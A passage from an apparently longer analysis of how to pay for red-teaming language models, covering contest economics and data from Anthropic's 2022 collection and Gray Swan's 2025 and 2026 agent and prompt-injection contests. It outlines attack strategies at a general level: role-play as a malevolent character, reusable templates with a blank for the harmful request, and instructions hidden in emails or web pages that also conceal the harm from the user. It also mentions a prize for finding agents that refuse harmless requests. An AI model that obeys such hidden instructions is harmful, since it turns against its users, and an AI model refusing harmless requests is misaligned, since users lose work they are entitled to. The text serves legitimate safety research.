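The searchers settle at six on A and four on B. Anyone who moved from A to B would be the fifth person there and expect $153 instead of $167. Anyone who moved from B to A would be the seventh there and earn $143 instead of $171. With any other split, at least one person would do better by switching.

The buyer needs only one person on A. If the other nine looked for B, the chance of finding it would be 92 per cent instead of 68. The five extra people on A tell the buyer nothing new, but each takes a share of the bounty that would otherwise all go to the first.

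Sharing the bounty reduces crowding. If the buyer paid the full $1,000 to everyone who found a failure, as a piece rate does when nobody checks for duplicates, looking for A would be worth $1,000 and looking for B $250. All ten would look for A, and the buyer would pay $10,000 to learn about one failure.

A larger bounty on B can produce the better division. With nine people on B, each expects to earn 10.3 per cent of its bounty. Any of them could switch to A and earn $500 by splitting that bounty with the person already there. To keep them on B, the buyer has to offer at least $4,865, or about five times the bounty on A. The person on A will stay there unless the bounty on B goes above about $10,600.

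The buyer expects to pay out $5,625 with bounties of $1,000 and $5,000, compared with $1,684 when both are $1,000. The extra $3,941 raises the chance of finding B by 24 percentage points, so it is worth paying only if finding B is worth more than about $16,000.

Leaving the bounty on B at $1,000 and cutting the bounty on A to $200 would be cheaper. The ratio is the same, so the searchers would divide in the same way, and the buyer would expect to pay only $1,125. But average earnings would fall by a third, and some of the ten searchers might not take part. Either way, the buyer has to know in advance that B exists and is harder to find than A.

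Design contests have a similar problem. In *Managing Delegated Search Over Design Spaces*, Erat and Krishnan (2012) model a firm that asks outsiders to search a range of possible solutions to an open-ended problem. They offer an explanation of why searchers cluster, and relate the breadth of the search to the awards and to how the firm specifies the problem. In a red-teaming exercise, the instructions specify the problem, so a worked example that people imitate can make them cluster even when the bounties are well chosen.

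### Do more entrants produce a better winner?

Economists have generally advised organisers to limit entry, because each additional rival makes everyone less likely to win and so less willing to work. *Incentives and Problem Uncertainty in Innovation Contests* (Boudreau, Lacetera and Lakhani, 2011) reports that in some models the ideal number of competitors is two. In practice, organisers often let anyone enter. Netflix offered $1 million in 2006 for a better way to predict which films its customers would like, and 5,169 individuals and teams submitted entries.

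An organiser who cares only about the best entry has a reason to ignore the economists' advice to limit the number of entrants. Suppose two well-motivated people each have a 20 per cent chance of finding a new kind of attack. The chance that at least one succeeds is 36 per cent. With twenty entrants, the poor odds of winning might discourage them so much that each has only a 5 per cent chance, but the chance that at least one succeeds would still be 64 per cent.

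Terwiesch and Xu (2008), in *Innovation Contests, Open Innovation, and Multiagent Problem Solving*, model both the loss of effort and the benefit of extra attempts when more people enter a contest. Extra entrants mostly discourage one another when the result depends mainly on expertise and effort, as in translation, but the variety they bring can make up for the lost effort when nobody knows which approach will work.

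Boudreau and colleagues tested this with data from TopCoder, a platform where programmers compete to solve problems and earn ratings that employers take seriously. In its regular contests, TopCoder divides several hundred entrants into "rooms" of at most twenty. Every room gets the same three problems and 75 minutes to solve them, and a computer scores the answers for correctness and speed. Prizes depend on each entrant's rank within their room.

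Boudreau and colleagues compared rooms that worked on the same problem with different numbers of people, nearly always between 15 and 20. Room sizes differed largely by accident, since entrants rarely divide evenly into groups of twenty and some people register but don't turn up. The researchers also adjusted for the skill of the people in each room. The data cover 645 problems and 9,661 pairings of a room with a problem, from contests held between 2001 and 2007.

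Each extra competitor lowered the average score in a room by 4.6 points, from a mean of about 283. The top score fell by only 0.9 points, which was not statistically significant.

Those averages combine two kinds of problem. About half the problems drew on only one of TopCoder's sixteen areas of knowledge, such as geometry or sorting, and programmers could usually adapt a standard solution. On these, each extra competitor reduced the top score by 5.5 points. On problems that combined several areas, each extra competitor raised the top score by about 2.2 points. One such problem involved calculating the chance of scoring in a three-a-side basketball game, and 47 of the 338 people who opened it solved it.

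Attacking a model resembles the first kind of problem when a well-known template still works, and extra red-teamers will mostly submit that template. Extra people are more useful when none of the attacks they already know work.

The TopCoder results come from a narrow range of contest sizes, though, and a sixteenth rival may not affect people in the same way as a two-hundredth. Boudreau and colleagues also had to infer effort from scores, because everyone had the same 75 minutes. Money seems to have mattered little in these contests. Only about a third of them offered cash, and extra competitors had much the same effect in the rest.

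It is unclear how more competition affects the strongest performers. *Incentives in Contests with Heterogeneous Solvers* corrects mistakes in Terwiesch and Xu's theory and shows that some highly expert entrants may work harder when more rivals join, since they can expect to face a better opponent. On TopCoder, however, extra competitors lowered scores most near the top, by 9.4 points each at the 90th percentile compared with 1.7 at the median. This doesn't refute the corrected theory, which predicts only that some experts may work harder. Part of the gap may also come from the scoring, because scores near zero can't fall much further.

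### What a bigger prize attracts

Buyers can also change the prize. Liu and colleagues tried this on Taskcn, a Chinese site where customers post a task with a prize and choose a winner from the entries. In June 2009, they posted 120 translation tasks and 28 programming tasks, and randomly set each prize at 100 or 300 yuan (about $15 or $44). For 80 of the translation tasks, they also posed as a contestant and submitted an excellent translation early that other people could read.

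The translation tasks attracted 3,671 entries, but only 533 were valid. The others were machine translations or copies of earlier entries. A typical task received about 31 entries, of which about five were valid. The invalid entries cost the customer no prize money, but someone had to filter them out. Liu and colleagues recruited three bilingual students to identify the machine translations and nine more to rate the remaining entries.

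Tripling the prize brought in about ten more entries per translation task, seven of them invalid. The larger prize attracted better translators, and the valid translations improved by a third of a point on a seven-point scale. But when the researchers compared translations by the same person, the larger prize made no detectable difference to quality. The programming tasks also received more entries with the larger prize, but their quality did not clearly improve.

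This contradicts the theory in two ways. Liu and colleagues' model predicts that a larger prize will make each person produce better work. It also predicts that, without an early strong entry to beat, the size of the prize won't affect how many people take part, because the greater reward and the stiffer competition cancel out. On Taskcn, more people took part when the prize was larger. *Crowdsourcing and All-Pay Auctions* (DiPalantino and Vojnovic, 2009) models people who choose among many contests, and does predict that larger prizes attract more of them. Participation rises with the logarithm of the prize, so each doubling of the prize adds the same number of entrants. The model fits Taskcn's records better for more experienced users.

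On Taskcn, planting a strong early translation had no clear effect on the total number of entries, but it reduced the number of valid entries by 1.3 per task, and the valid entries that still came in scored 0.6 points lower. Good translators tended to go elsewhere, while people who were pasting in machine translations carried on, presumably because they had almost nothing to lose. This is surprising, because a strong early entry should discourage people who can't beat it.

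Liu and colleagues attribute the fall in quality mostly to who entered. That can't be the whole explanation, because the same person also produced worse translations on tasks with a planted entry than on tasks without one. Perhaps people put in less work once they saw they would probably lose.

Liu and colleagues suggest hiding entries, and perhaps contestants' past records, so that a good early entry doesn't put people off. This seems sensible for translation, but in red-teaming, people who can't see what others have found are more likely to find it again. In the ten-person example, announcing that somebody had found A would send everyone else to B, provided that later finders got no share of the bounty. An organiser could publish the types of failure already found and keep the winning prompts secret, but skilled entrants would still learn that some of the prizes had gone.

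### New ideas or safe variations

A contestant who already has a good entry can improve it slightly or try something different. Gross (2020), in *Creativity Under Fire*, studied this choice in contests to design company logos. The 2018 working paper covers 122 contests, which on average offered $250 and attracted 96 designs from 33 designers in eight days. Only the winner was paid. During the contest, the customer could rate designs from one to five stars. Designers saw their own ratings and the distribution of their rivals' ratings.

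Gross used image-comparison software to measure how closely each new design resembled the same person's earlier work. To isolate the effect of ratings, he compared how designers responded to ratings they had seen with how they responded to ratings the customer had not yet posted. Customers logged in at irregular times, so the timing of ratings was close to random.

Designers with a five-star rating and no five-star rival mostly reworked their successful design. Their new entries were more than twice as similar to their own earlier ones as those of designers with only low ratings were to theirs. Strong competition reversed at least half of this effect. But when competition became intense, designers stopped submitting anything. They were most likely to try something original when they faced one rival of similar quality and had about an even chance of winning.

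Gross explains this with a model in which a designer's chance of winning is the combined score of their own designs divided by the combined score of everyone's designs. In an invented example, a designer already has one design with a score of 1. A variation on it would add another design with a score of 1, while a new idea would have a 40 per cent chance of scoring 4 and a 60 per cent chance of scoring 0.25.

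| Rivals' combined score | Chance of winning with no new entry | With a variation | With a new idea |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 66.7% | 80.0% | 79.2% |
| 5 | 16.7% | 28.6% | 32.0% |
| 500 | 0.2% | 0.4% | 0.5% |

When rivals are weak, the designer is already ahead and does slightly better with the safe variation. When they are stronger, a second ordinary design won't be enough, so the new idea is worth the risk. When the competition is overwhelming, the new idea is still the better choice, but it adds less than a dollar to expected winnings from a $250 prize, so few people would draw a logo for it.

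The explanation depends on new ideas being risky but better on average. Gross checked this by asking professional designers to rate the five-star logos again on a longer scale. The designers rated the original logos higher on average and disagreed more about them.

The designer with five stars is in much the same position as a red-teamer whose locksmith story works, except that submitting many entries is nearly useless in a logo contest. Gross estimates that almost 2,000 one-star designs would raise a designer's chances only as much as one five-star design. A red-teaming contest limits the value of volume in this way only if it rewards the best entries. If it ranks people by how many of their prompts work, a template remains just as valuable.

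Logo designers also had less opportunity to copy one another than red-teamers would. The platform bans people who copy, and even the designs most like a rival's were not very similar to it. Nobody owns a red-teaming idea such as asking for instructions in the form of a bedtime story, so a red-teaming contest could easily reduce repetition by each person but increase it across the group.

### When many attempts are worth the duplication

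The value of another searcher depends on how hard the failure is to find. In the ten-person example, the first person to look for B adds 25 percentage points to the chance of finding it, and the ninth adds only 2.5, because somebody has probably found it by then. If each person had only a 2 per cent chance, the first would add 2 points and the ninth would still add 1.7, because searchers seldom repeat one another's successes when a failure is that hard to find. Even the hundredth would add 0.27 points.

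In general, if *k* people are already looking and each has a chance *p* of success, one more person adds *p*(1 − *p*)^*k* to the chance that someone succeeds. The buyer can multiply this by the value of the find and compare the result with the cost of that person's time and of checking their submissions. If the find is worth $20,000, the ninth searcher is worth about $500 when *p* is 25 per cent and $340 when it is 2 per cent. The hundredth is worth practically nothing at 25 per cent but still $54 at 2 per cent.

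All of this assumes that people search independently. The 26 or so invalid entries in a typical Taskcn translation contest were hardly 26 separate attempts, and a hundred red-teamers who have read the same list of tricks may not be much better than ten. Recruiting people who think differently may be more useful than recruiting more people. Boudreau and colleagues cite a study by Lars Bo Jeppesen and Karim Lakhani (2010) of InnoCentive, a site where companies post scientific problems. Solvers there were more likely to succeed when their expertise was further from the field of the problem.

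Large contests can find things that the organiser missed. In 2000, the Canadian mining company Goldcorp offered $500,000 for help in finding gold at a disappointing mine in Ontario. More than 1,400 people took part, and Boudreau and colleagues report that the contest led to 44 new productive sites. People tend to write about contests that succeed, so this example is weak evidence of how often contests work.

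Prize contests also take up the losers' time, even if the buyer doesn't pay for it. Abernethy and Frongillo (2011), in *A Collaborative Mechanism for Crowdsourcing Prediction Problems*, note that the winners of the Netflix Prize apparently put in over $1 million of effort to win $1 million. They argue that the other teams' work was effectively wasted, and that the leading teams had good reason to keep their methods secret. Their alternative pays each participant according to how much they improve a shared solution, so a contribution that only repeats an earlier one earns nothing.

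Red-teaming contests can waste less work than other contests, because a losing prompt may still expose a failure, and the organiser can train on it if the rules allow. The buyer gets a large dataset for the price of a few prizes, but the people who produced most of it earn nothing and may not come back. On Taskcn, experienced users were the ones who avoided contests they were likely to lose.

TopCoder's rooms are one way to limit this. Prizes within each room give people a realistic chance of winning something, while the event as a whole still produces hundreds of attempts. A red-teaming organiser could also give each room a different type of failure to look for, which would stop everyone from crowding onto the easiest one. TopCoder gave all its rooms the same problems, so its data can't show how well that would work.

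## What did paid red-team collections contain?

In August 2022, Anthropic released a collection of red-team prompts and an account of how it had paid for them. Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022) report in *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* that 324 crowdworkers in the United States made 38,961 attacks on the company's models between November 2021 and June 2022.

Each worker held a conversation with an AI assistant and tried to get it to say something harmful. Workers could choose any topic, and the instructions listed some examples. Workers were asked to be creative, to keep to one topic per conversation and to write down beforehand what they planned to try. After each turn, the worker saw two possible answers and picked the more harmful one, so the conversations also produced preference data. At the end, workers rated their own success from 0 to 4. Five conversations, usually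 on five different topics, made up a set.

Anthropic recruited 307 of the workers through Mechanical Turk and the other 17 through Upwork, a freelance marketplace. Upwork workers earned $20 an hour. Mechanical Turk workers earned between $7.50 and $9.50 for each completed set of five conversations, whether or not their attacks worked. They could finish at least two sets an hour, which comes to $15 or more. At two sets an hour, each conversation takes six minutes. A worker who spent only two minutes on each would have earned between $45 and $57 an hour.

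Some workers saved time by reusing a template that asked for an insulting term for something, beginning with a particular letter. They changed the thing and the letter each time. Ganguli and colleagues attribute this to the pay, since people on Mechanical Turk earn more by finishing more tasks in the same time. Many of these attacks are redundant, according to the dataset's documentation. The multitask model predicts this result when a buyer pays for volume and asks for creativity without paying for it. But Ganguli and colleagues don't report how many attacks used the template or how many workers wrote them, so these attacks may have been a minor nuisance or a large part of the data.

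The workers generally enjoyed the job, and many felt they were helping to make AI less harmful. Ganguli and colleagues thought the workers' attacks were more varied than those in an earlier public dataset of about 5,000 conversations, partly because they had collected more, but they didn't measure the variety.

### What counted as a success, and what was missing

Workers rated about 35 per cent of their own attacks as successful. To see whether other people would agree, the researchers had three reviewers read each of 1,000 transcripts. They measured agreement with Fleiss's kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. Kappa for the original worker and the three reviewers was 0.32 on the five-point scale, and 0.49 when the researchers reduced the scale to success or failure. The highest figure was 0.55, for the reviewers alone on the simpler scale. If Anthropic had paid a bounty for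 each successful attack, much of the money would have depended on who judged the attacks.

The reviewers all came from Upwork and earned at least $20 an hour. Content-moderation professionals had advised Anthropic to pay for time, because quotas add to the stress of reading upsetting material. The aim was to protect the reviewers' welfare, but paying for time also meant that they gained nothing by hurrying.

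Reviewers labelled each transcript with up to two of twenty topics. The most common were discrimination, hate speech, violence, non-violent wrongdoing such as lying and cheating, and bullying. Of these five, attacks involving non-violent wrongdoing succeeded relatively often, perhaps because it is less obvious. Success didn't affect pay, so workers had no financial reason to favour this topic. The label "Other" was also common, so a buyer who measured coverage against the twenty topics would have missed part of what the workers found.

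Anthropic's own staff, testing the models informally, got harmful answers by asking a model to play a malevolent character. The released dataset contains no such attacks. The trick worked on models trained with RLHF, which were the target of only about a fifth of the attacks, but that was still 7,871 attempts. The dataset also has no attacks that ask for harmful computer code, although the models had learned some programming.

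The instructions may be as much to blame for these gaps as the piece rate. Ganguli and colleagues say they could have told workers that attacks involving code were possible, but chose not to because they didn't want to narrow people's thinking. They also note that more experts might have thought of such attacks. A crowdworker who didn't know that the assistant could write programs would probably have missed them even on an hourly wage.

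### How few people did most of the work

About 50 of the roughly 300 workers made around 80 per cent of the attacks. They averaged more than 600 conversations each, compared with about 30 for everyone else. At six minutes per conversation, 600 conversations would take 60 hours.

One way to express this is the effective number of contributors. If *s*ᵢ is the share of the items that person *i* supplied, the effective number is

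*N* = 1 / Σ *s*ᵢ²

The sum is the chance that two items drawn at random (putting the first back before drawing the second) came from the same person. If 300 people supply equal shares, the chance is 1 in 300 and the effective number is 300. If one person supplies everything, the effective number is 1.

Ganguli and colleagues also give the prolific group as about 15 per cent of the workers, which is 45 people out of 300. Suppose those 45 split their 80 per cent equally and the other 255 split the remaining 20 per cent equally. The sum is then

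45 × (0.80/45)² + 255 × (0.20/255)² = 0.01422 + 0.00016 = 0.01438

and 1/0.01438 is about 70. With 50 prolific workers instead of 45, it would be 77.

The true figure must be lower unless everyone in each group did the same amount, because inequality within a group raises the sum of squares. For example, if five of the 45 each supplied 6 per cent of the data and the other forty each supplied 1.25 per cent, the effective number would drop to 41.

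In some respects, this dataset from 300 people is more like one from seventy at most. Any average over the attacks mainly reflects the habits of the most prolific workers. Ganguli and colleagues therefore checked that their comparisons between models still held after adjusting for differences between workers.

The effective number doesn't measure repetition, since one person could write 600 different attacks and seventy people could all send in the locksmith story. Templates are quick to use, so the people who used them may well have been among the most prolific, but the published figures don't show whether they were. Other researchers could check, because each attack in the released data carries an anonymous worker number.

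### The 2025 agent competition

The AI security company Gray Swan ran a much larger collection as a contest in March and April 2025. The targets were AI agents, models that can use tools to look up records, send messages or make purchases. Zou, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment*, report that almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts to get agents to break their rules, for instance by disclosing another patient's medical records. More than 62,000 attempts succeeded. The contest covered 44 forbidden behaviours and 22 models, and the organisers hid the models' names.

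The contest offered $171,800 in prizes, funded by the UK AI Security Institute, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The rules in Gray Swan's *Agent Red Teaming* divided the money among five kinds of prize. A "break" is a successful attack.

| Prize | Money | How to win it |
|---|---|---|
| Leaderboards | $86,000 | Make more breaks than other people, with speed deciding ties |
| Shared pools | $45,000 | Make any break, for an equal share per break |
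| First-break bounties | $25,800 | Be the first to break a model on every behaviour released in one wave ($300 each) |
| Over-refusals | $10,000 | Find the most cases of agents refusing harmless requests |
| Newcomers | $5,000 | Be one of the first 50 new users to make a break ($100 each) |

A participant could score only once for each behaviour on each model, so sending forty versions of the locksmith story to one model earned no more than sending the first that worked. But a participant who sent the same text to all 22 models could score 22 times.

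Under the same rule, a participant who had already broken a behaviour on a model also gained nothing by finding a second, different way to break it. According to Gray Swan (2025), the top five participants all finished with 924 breaks and were ranked by speed. There were at most 968 combinations of model and behaviour, and two of the models joined late, so these five had probably broken everything they could score on. After that, they had nothing to gain on the leaderboard by looking for new weaknesses.

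The other prizes did little to reward originality. Within each shared pool, every break was worth the same, whether hundreds of people had made it or only one. The first-break bounty went to the first person to break a whole set of behaviours on one model, and the quickest way to do that is to have a template that works on most of them. Only the over-refusal prize, which accounted for 6 per cent of the money, required each participant's entries to be "meaningfully distinct from each other", but they didn't have to differ from other people's.

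Microsoft handled this differently in a smaller contest on similar attacks. According to Microsoft's *Announcing the winners of the adaptive prompt injection challenge* (2025), teams shared $10,000 and earned bonus points for solving a level early and for solving levels that few other teams solved. The organisers didn't have to know in advance which levels were hard, because the second bonus depended on how many teams solved each one. However, each level was a combination of scenario, model and defence, so this bonus rewarded unusual targets rather than unusual methods.

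Gray Swan paid 161 people, or about one participant in twelve. The top ten earned a combined $53,712, 31 per cent of the money. They also made 8,955 breaks, about 14 per cent of the total if breaks were counted the same way in the leaderboard and the total. The prize for first place was only $2,000, and the person in fourth place earned the most overall, $9,262.

Zou and colleagues looked for near-duplicates among the successful single-message attacks. They used a language model to turn each attack into a list of numbers representing its meaning, and linked attacks on different behaviours when their numbers were almost the same. Most attacks were tailored to one behaviour and model, but a significant minority belonged to clusters that worked on several with minimal changes. One template, which had a blank for the harmful request, worked on 58 per cent of the behaviours on one Google model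 and on 33 per cent on models from two other companies.

The researchers kept 4,700 attacks, about 8 per cent of the successes, for a permanent test set. They applied a stricter automatic judge and then took at most five attacks for each combination of behaviour and model. There were 968 combinations, so the set could hold no more than 4,840 attacks, and an attack could be left out without being bad. The contest had produced about 64 successes per combination, but the limit shows that the researchers thought at most five were worth having for this purpose.

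### The 2026 prompt-injection competition

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a later Gray Swan contest with a narrower goal. In an indirect prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in something an agent will read, such as an email or a web page. Participants had to make the agent do something harmful and, in nearly all scenarios, keep any sign of it out of the agent's reply to the user. The 464 participants competed for a $40,000 prize pool.

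Participants could try an attack and see how the agent responded before deciding whether to submit it for judging. They made 271,588 attempts and 67,634 submissions. Of the submissions, 8,648 succeeded, which is 13 per cent of submissions and 3 per cent of attempts.

These figures leave out exact copies, which the organisers found by computing a hash of each attack, a short code derived from its text. Identical texts have the same hash, but changing a single comma produces a different one, so a near-duplicate looks like a new attack. The organisers also compared only attacks on the same model and behaviour, so text reused on another model stayed in.

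Dziemian and colleagues acknowledge that some people may have made many attempts with the same strategy, which could distort their estimates of how well each strategy works. They left these attempts in because they weren't sure how best to remove them. Removing them is difficult because two attacks that share a strategy can differ in the detail that makes one of them work, and a filter strict enough to catch every reworded copy would probably also discard some of these distinct attacks.

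Repetition also makes it hard to tell whether a contest is running out of discoveries. Against each model, successes rose roughly in a straight line with the number of attempts. Participants could have kept finding new weaknesses at a steady rate, or they could just as well have found a few good templates and kept reusing them. For two of the models, successes rose sharply at about the time participants discovered templates that worked widely, which suggests that reuse explains at least part of the pattern.

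The researchers found five clusters of nearly identical attacks that worked on at least three scenarios. One person wrote all 63 attacks in the largest cluster, which succeeded in 21 of the 41 scenarios and against 9 of the 13 models. Each of the next three clusters also came from a single person. Nine people contributed to the fifth, and they may have copied a well-known technique or come up with it independently.

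The five clusters contain only 117 of the 8,648 successful attacks, so they don't show that most of the data was repetitive. But the method finds only attacks with similar wording, so it would miss someone who reused an idea and rewrote the text each time.

Work was at least as concentrated as in Anthropic's collection. The 50 most active people accounted for about 88 per cent of the attempts and a similar share of the submissions and successes. By the same calculation as before, the effective number of contributors was at most 64. Concentration looks much the same when people compete for prizes, which is a reason not to blame it on piece rates. Some people have more time, skill or enthusiasm for this kind of work.

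The table compares the cost of the three collections. The $60,000 figure for the first is Ganguli and colleagues' minimum estimate of the crowdworkers' cost.

| Collection | Paid to contributors | Attempts | Successes | Cost per attempt | Cost per success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2022 | At least $60,000 | 38,961 | About 13,600 | $1.54 | $4.40 |
| Agent competition, 2025 | $171,800 | About 1.8 million | About 62,000 | $0.10 | $2.77 |
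| Prompt-injection competition, 2026 | $40,000 | 271,588 | 8,648 | $0.15 | $4.63 |

Attempts cost far less in the contests because most participants earned nothing. The costs per success are closer, but success was judged differently. In Anthropic's collection, workers judged their own attempts, while in the contests an automatic judge had to confirm each success. The contests also tested newer models on different tasks.

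### When reuse is useful

A developer may want to know that the same attack works in many places. If one template succeeds in 21 scenarios, the problem is probably in how models follow instructions in general, and patching each scenario separately won't fix it. Dziemian and colleagues draw this conclusion from their largest cluster, and Zou and colleagues treat the spread of templates as evidence of weaknesses that different models share.

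On this view, paying for every combination of model and behaviour is a sensible rule. A general weakness is more dangerous than a narrow one, and the rule pays more for finding it without anyone having to judge how general it is. Participants who reuse a template are then giving the sponsors what they want, not gaming the rule. Reusing the insult template in Anthropic's collection is harder to defend, because the instructions asked for creativity and new examples of the template revealed little about where else the model was weak.

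Dziemian and colleagues also tested how well attacks transfer by running 2,679 successful attacks against all 13 models from the contest and two others. The 44 attacks that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5, the most resistant model, succeeded between 44 and 81 per cent of the time on the other models. Attacks that had beaten Qwen3 VL, one of the weaker models, worked fairly often on other weak models but never on Opus. A template that breaks several weak models may therefore reveal little about the strong ones. The contest may exaggerate how well attacks transfer, because participants could see what worked on one model and adapt it for the next.

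That experiment weakens the case for paying contributors to reuse their own attacks. The organisers ran about 39,000 tests without paying anyone to submit the same attack again. Once a buyer has a template that works, they can use software to test it on other models and, if the template has a blank for the request, on other behaviours. People are more useful for finding the template.

Rerunning attacks also shows which ones succeeded by luck. Many of the 2,679 attacks failed when the researchers reran them on the model they had originally beaten. In another contest, Gray Swan required each attack to succeed on several test cases, and about 7 per cent of submissions passed. This requirement gives people a reason to make an attack reliable before they submit it, but it doesn't screen out attacks that reuse a reliable template.

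How much the repetition matters depends on what the buyer wants to learn. NIST, the American standards agency, reports as a key finding of the prompt-injection competition that at least one attack succeeded against every model. One genuine success per model establishes this, however many copies were also submitted. Repetition distorts success rates more easily, because a person who makes thousands of attempts with a poor template lowers the rate for whichever models they chose. Dziemian and colleagues were somewhat reassured that most models faced between 130 and 160 different attackers, and that models with more attackers didn't have clearly higher success rates. To measure coverage, a buyer would need a count of distinct weaknesses, which none of the three collections provides.

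### Why the effect of pay is still unclear

Anthropic's collection comes closest to a comparison of payment schemes, because some workers were paid by the set and others by the hour. The released data records each worker's platform, so someone could test whether the hourly workers, who came from Upwork, wrote fewer near-duplicates. But there were only 17 of them, and Anthropic didn't assign people to platforms at random. It also worked more closely with the Upwork group, some of whom shared a chat channel with the research staff. If their attacks were more varied, hourly pay would be only one of several possible reasons. Ganguli and colleagues' explanation for the templates is plausible, but they inferred it from the workers' incentive without a comparison to workers who had a different one.

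In the 2025 competition, all the prizes were open to every participant at once, and a single break could count towards a leaderboard, a shared pool and a first-break bounty. There is no way to tell which prize a participant was pursuing when they reused a template. Some may not have been motivated by money at all, since the ten leading participants also won fast-tracked job interviews at Gray Swan and the UK AI Security Institute. The prompt-injection competition also had no second group working on the same scenarios under different rules.

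Comparing one collection with another doesn't help much either. Between 2022 and 2026, models became harder to attack, the targets changed from chatbots to agents, and knowledge of how to attack them spread. Crowdworkers choosing among small online tasks are also very different from the hobbyists and security researchers who sign up for a contest, and each scheme may have attracted people who do well under it.

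To isolate the effect of pay, an organiser would have to randomly assign contributors to different pay schemes and have them all attack the same models. The randomised experiments on paying for novelty do much the same with other tasks. Contests are now large enough to make this practical. Kahn (2026), in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*, reports that the company reopened its arena in October 2026 with $300,000 in prizes. Participants might reasonably object to competing under different rules, so the organiser would probably need to give each group its own leaderboard and an equal share of the prize money.

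## Why is it hard to pay for rare failures?

About 3 per cent of attempts succeeded in the 2026 prompt-injection competition, so participants could soon tell what worked. When a failure is much rarer, contributors have few successes to learn from, and most of what they submit will be mistakes or false claims. The buyer then has to sort through these to find the few real failures.

*Beat the Machine* (Attenberg, Ipeirotis and Provost, 2011) describes this problem in testing classifiers that estimate how likely a web page is to contain hate speech or adult content, so that advertisers can avoid it. Fewer than one web page in 1,000 contains hate speech. If a classifier correctly labels 95 per cent of hateful pages and 95 per cent of harmless ones, a reviewer reading at random has to read about 20,000 pages to find one hateful page that it missed. Those pages will also include about 1,000 harmless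 ones that it wrongly flagged.

Companies usually shorten the search by reviewing pages on which the classifier is unsure. This finds many errors, but only where the companies already expected them. Attenberg and colleagues wanted to find "unknown unknowns", cases in which the classifier is confident and wrong. They offered a bounty for these cases and had to redesign it three times.

### Three redesigns of a bounty

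At first, the researchers paid workers on Mechanical Turk 1 cent for every five web addresses and up to 50 cents for each page that the classifier got wrong. Trusted judges, recruited separately from the workers to prevent some kinds of gaming, decided what each page contained. But the judges took between a few minutes and a few hours, and in the meantime workers couldn't tell whether they were doing well.

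The researchers then had the classifier score each page immediately. A player who disagreed with the result could submit the page for provisional points, which turned into money once a judge agreed with the player. This made the game faster, but players mostly submitted harmless pages that the classifier had flagged as hateful. Those were easy to find because nearly everything it flagged was harmless. The researchers had offered to pay for any error, so players looked for the easy ones, as the searchers did in the ten-person example.

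Some players also cheated by submitting random addresses and always claiming that the classifier was wrong. They risked almost nothing and could earn 50 cents if a judge mistakenly accepted a false claim.

In response, the researchers split the game into two tasks, one for offensive pages that the classifier had passed as harmless and one for harmless pages that it had flagged. In the first task, they could immediately reject any page that the classifier rated clearly hateful. This removed the incentive to call such a page harmless and hope that a judge would agree.

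Finally, they made the bounty depend on how confident the classifier was in its wrong answer. A player earned the full 50 cents if it was close to 100 per cent confident, and proportionally less if it was 75 per cent confident. Players could also earn a small bonus for a page that the classifier got right but was unsure about.

### What the bounty found

The researchers compared the bounty with stratified sampling, the usual way of testing such a classifier. They grouped pages by the classifier's confidence and took the same number at random from each group, which finds more errors than sampling all pages equally. For hate speech, the classifier was wrong on 9 per cent of the sampled pages and 27 per cent of the pages players submitted. For adult content, the figures were 16 and just over 25 per cent.

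A quarter of the errors that players found were severe, meaning that the classifier had labelled an offensive page acceptable with 100 per cent confidence, whereas most of the errors found by sampling were near misses. The players had no special training, so this is good evidence that a bounty can find failures that ordinary testing does not.

It is less clear that the bounty was cheaper. Players saw the classifier's verdict before submitting, and nobody counted the pages they tried and discarded. Ipeirotis's slides *Crowdsourcing using Mechanical Turk*, which cover the project, put the cost of a student labelling 200 websites at $15, or 7.5 cents each. At that rate, checking 100 sampled pages costs $7.50 and finds nine hate-speech errors, at 83 cents per error. Checking 100 submitted pages costs the same $7.50 plus 20 cents in base pay and up to $13.50 in bounties, and finds 27 errors, at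 no more than 79 cents per error. For adult content, sampling is cheaper, at 47 cents per error compared with up to 81 cents for the bounty. These estimates leave out the small bonuses, but they suggest that the main benefit of the bounty was the kind of error it found.

The players' errors also had something in common. When Attenberg and colleagues trained a new classifier on some of them, it did well on the rest. It did badly on the errors found by sampling, and a classifier trained on those did badly on the players' errors. The two methods found different weaknesses, so a buyer might want both.

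The bounty didn't stop repetition. Ipeirotis recalls that in an earlier project, workers looking for examples of a given kind of page had no incentive to find new content, and after a while they sent in pages similar to earlier ones. The classifier scored very well in tests, because the test pages were also similar, and then failed with high confidence on kinds of page that nobody had submitted. A bounty for errors gave people a reason to look elsewhere, but once they found a hole, such as pornography in several languages, they kept returning to it. The team couldn't close the holes just by adding the errors to the existing classifier, because that made it perform worse.

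Ipeirotis therefore describes a reward with three levels. The highest is for a confident error that the team could not have predicted, the middle for a confident error of a known kind, and the lowest for a page the classifier was already unsure about. He gives no results for this scheme.

### The base-rate problem

When real failures are rare, even a fairly accurate check can accept mostly false ones. Suppose a buyer offers $20 for each example of a rare failure and receives 10,000 submissions. The check correctly accepts 90 per cent of the real failures and wrongly accepts 5 per cent of the rest.

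| Share of submissions that are real | Real items accepted | False items accepted | Share of accepted items that are real | Cost per real item |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 900 | 450 | 67% | $30 |
| 1% | 90 | 495 | 15% | $130 |
| 0.1% | 9 | About 500 | Under 2% | About $1,130 |

If *p* is the share of submissions that are real, *s* is the share of real failures that the check catches, and *f* is the share of false items that it wrongly passes, then the share of accepted items that are real is

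*ps* / (*ps* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

When *p* is small, reducing wrong passes helps much more than catching more of the real failures. If *p* is 1 per cent, cutting wrong passes from 5 per cent to 0.5 per cent would raise the share of passed items that are real failures from 15 to 65 per cent. Catching every real failure would raise it to only 17 per cent.

A second reviewer can help for the same reason. If the second reviewer is as accurate as the first and makes unrelated mistakes, both accept 81 real items and about 25 false ones, so 77 per cent of the accepted items are real. The improvement is much smaller if both reviewers follow the same vague guidelines or use the same language model, because they tend to make the same mistakes.

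Rarity also makes it harder to judge the reviewers. In an example from Ipeirotis, 85 per cent of websites are suitable for everyone and 15 per cent are pornographic. A lazy worker who marks every site as suitable is wrong 15 per cent of the time, while a careful worker who misjudges 20 per cent of each kind is wrong more often. When only 1 per cent of submissions are real, a reviewer who rejects everything is right 99 per cent of the time, compared with 95 per cent for the check in the table.

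### When contributors learn what passes

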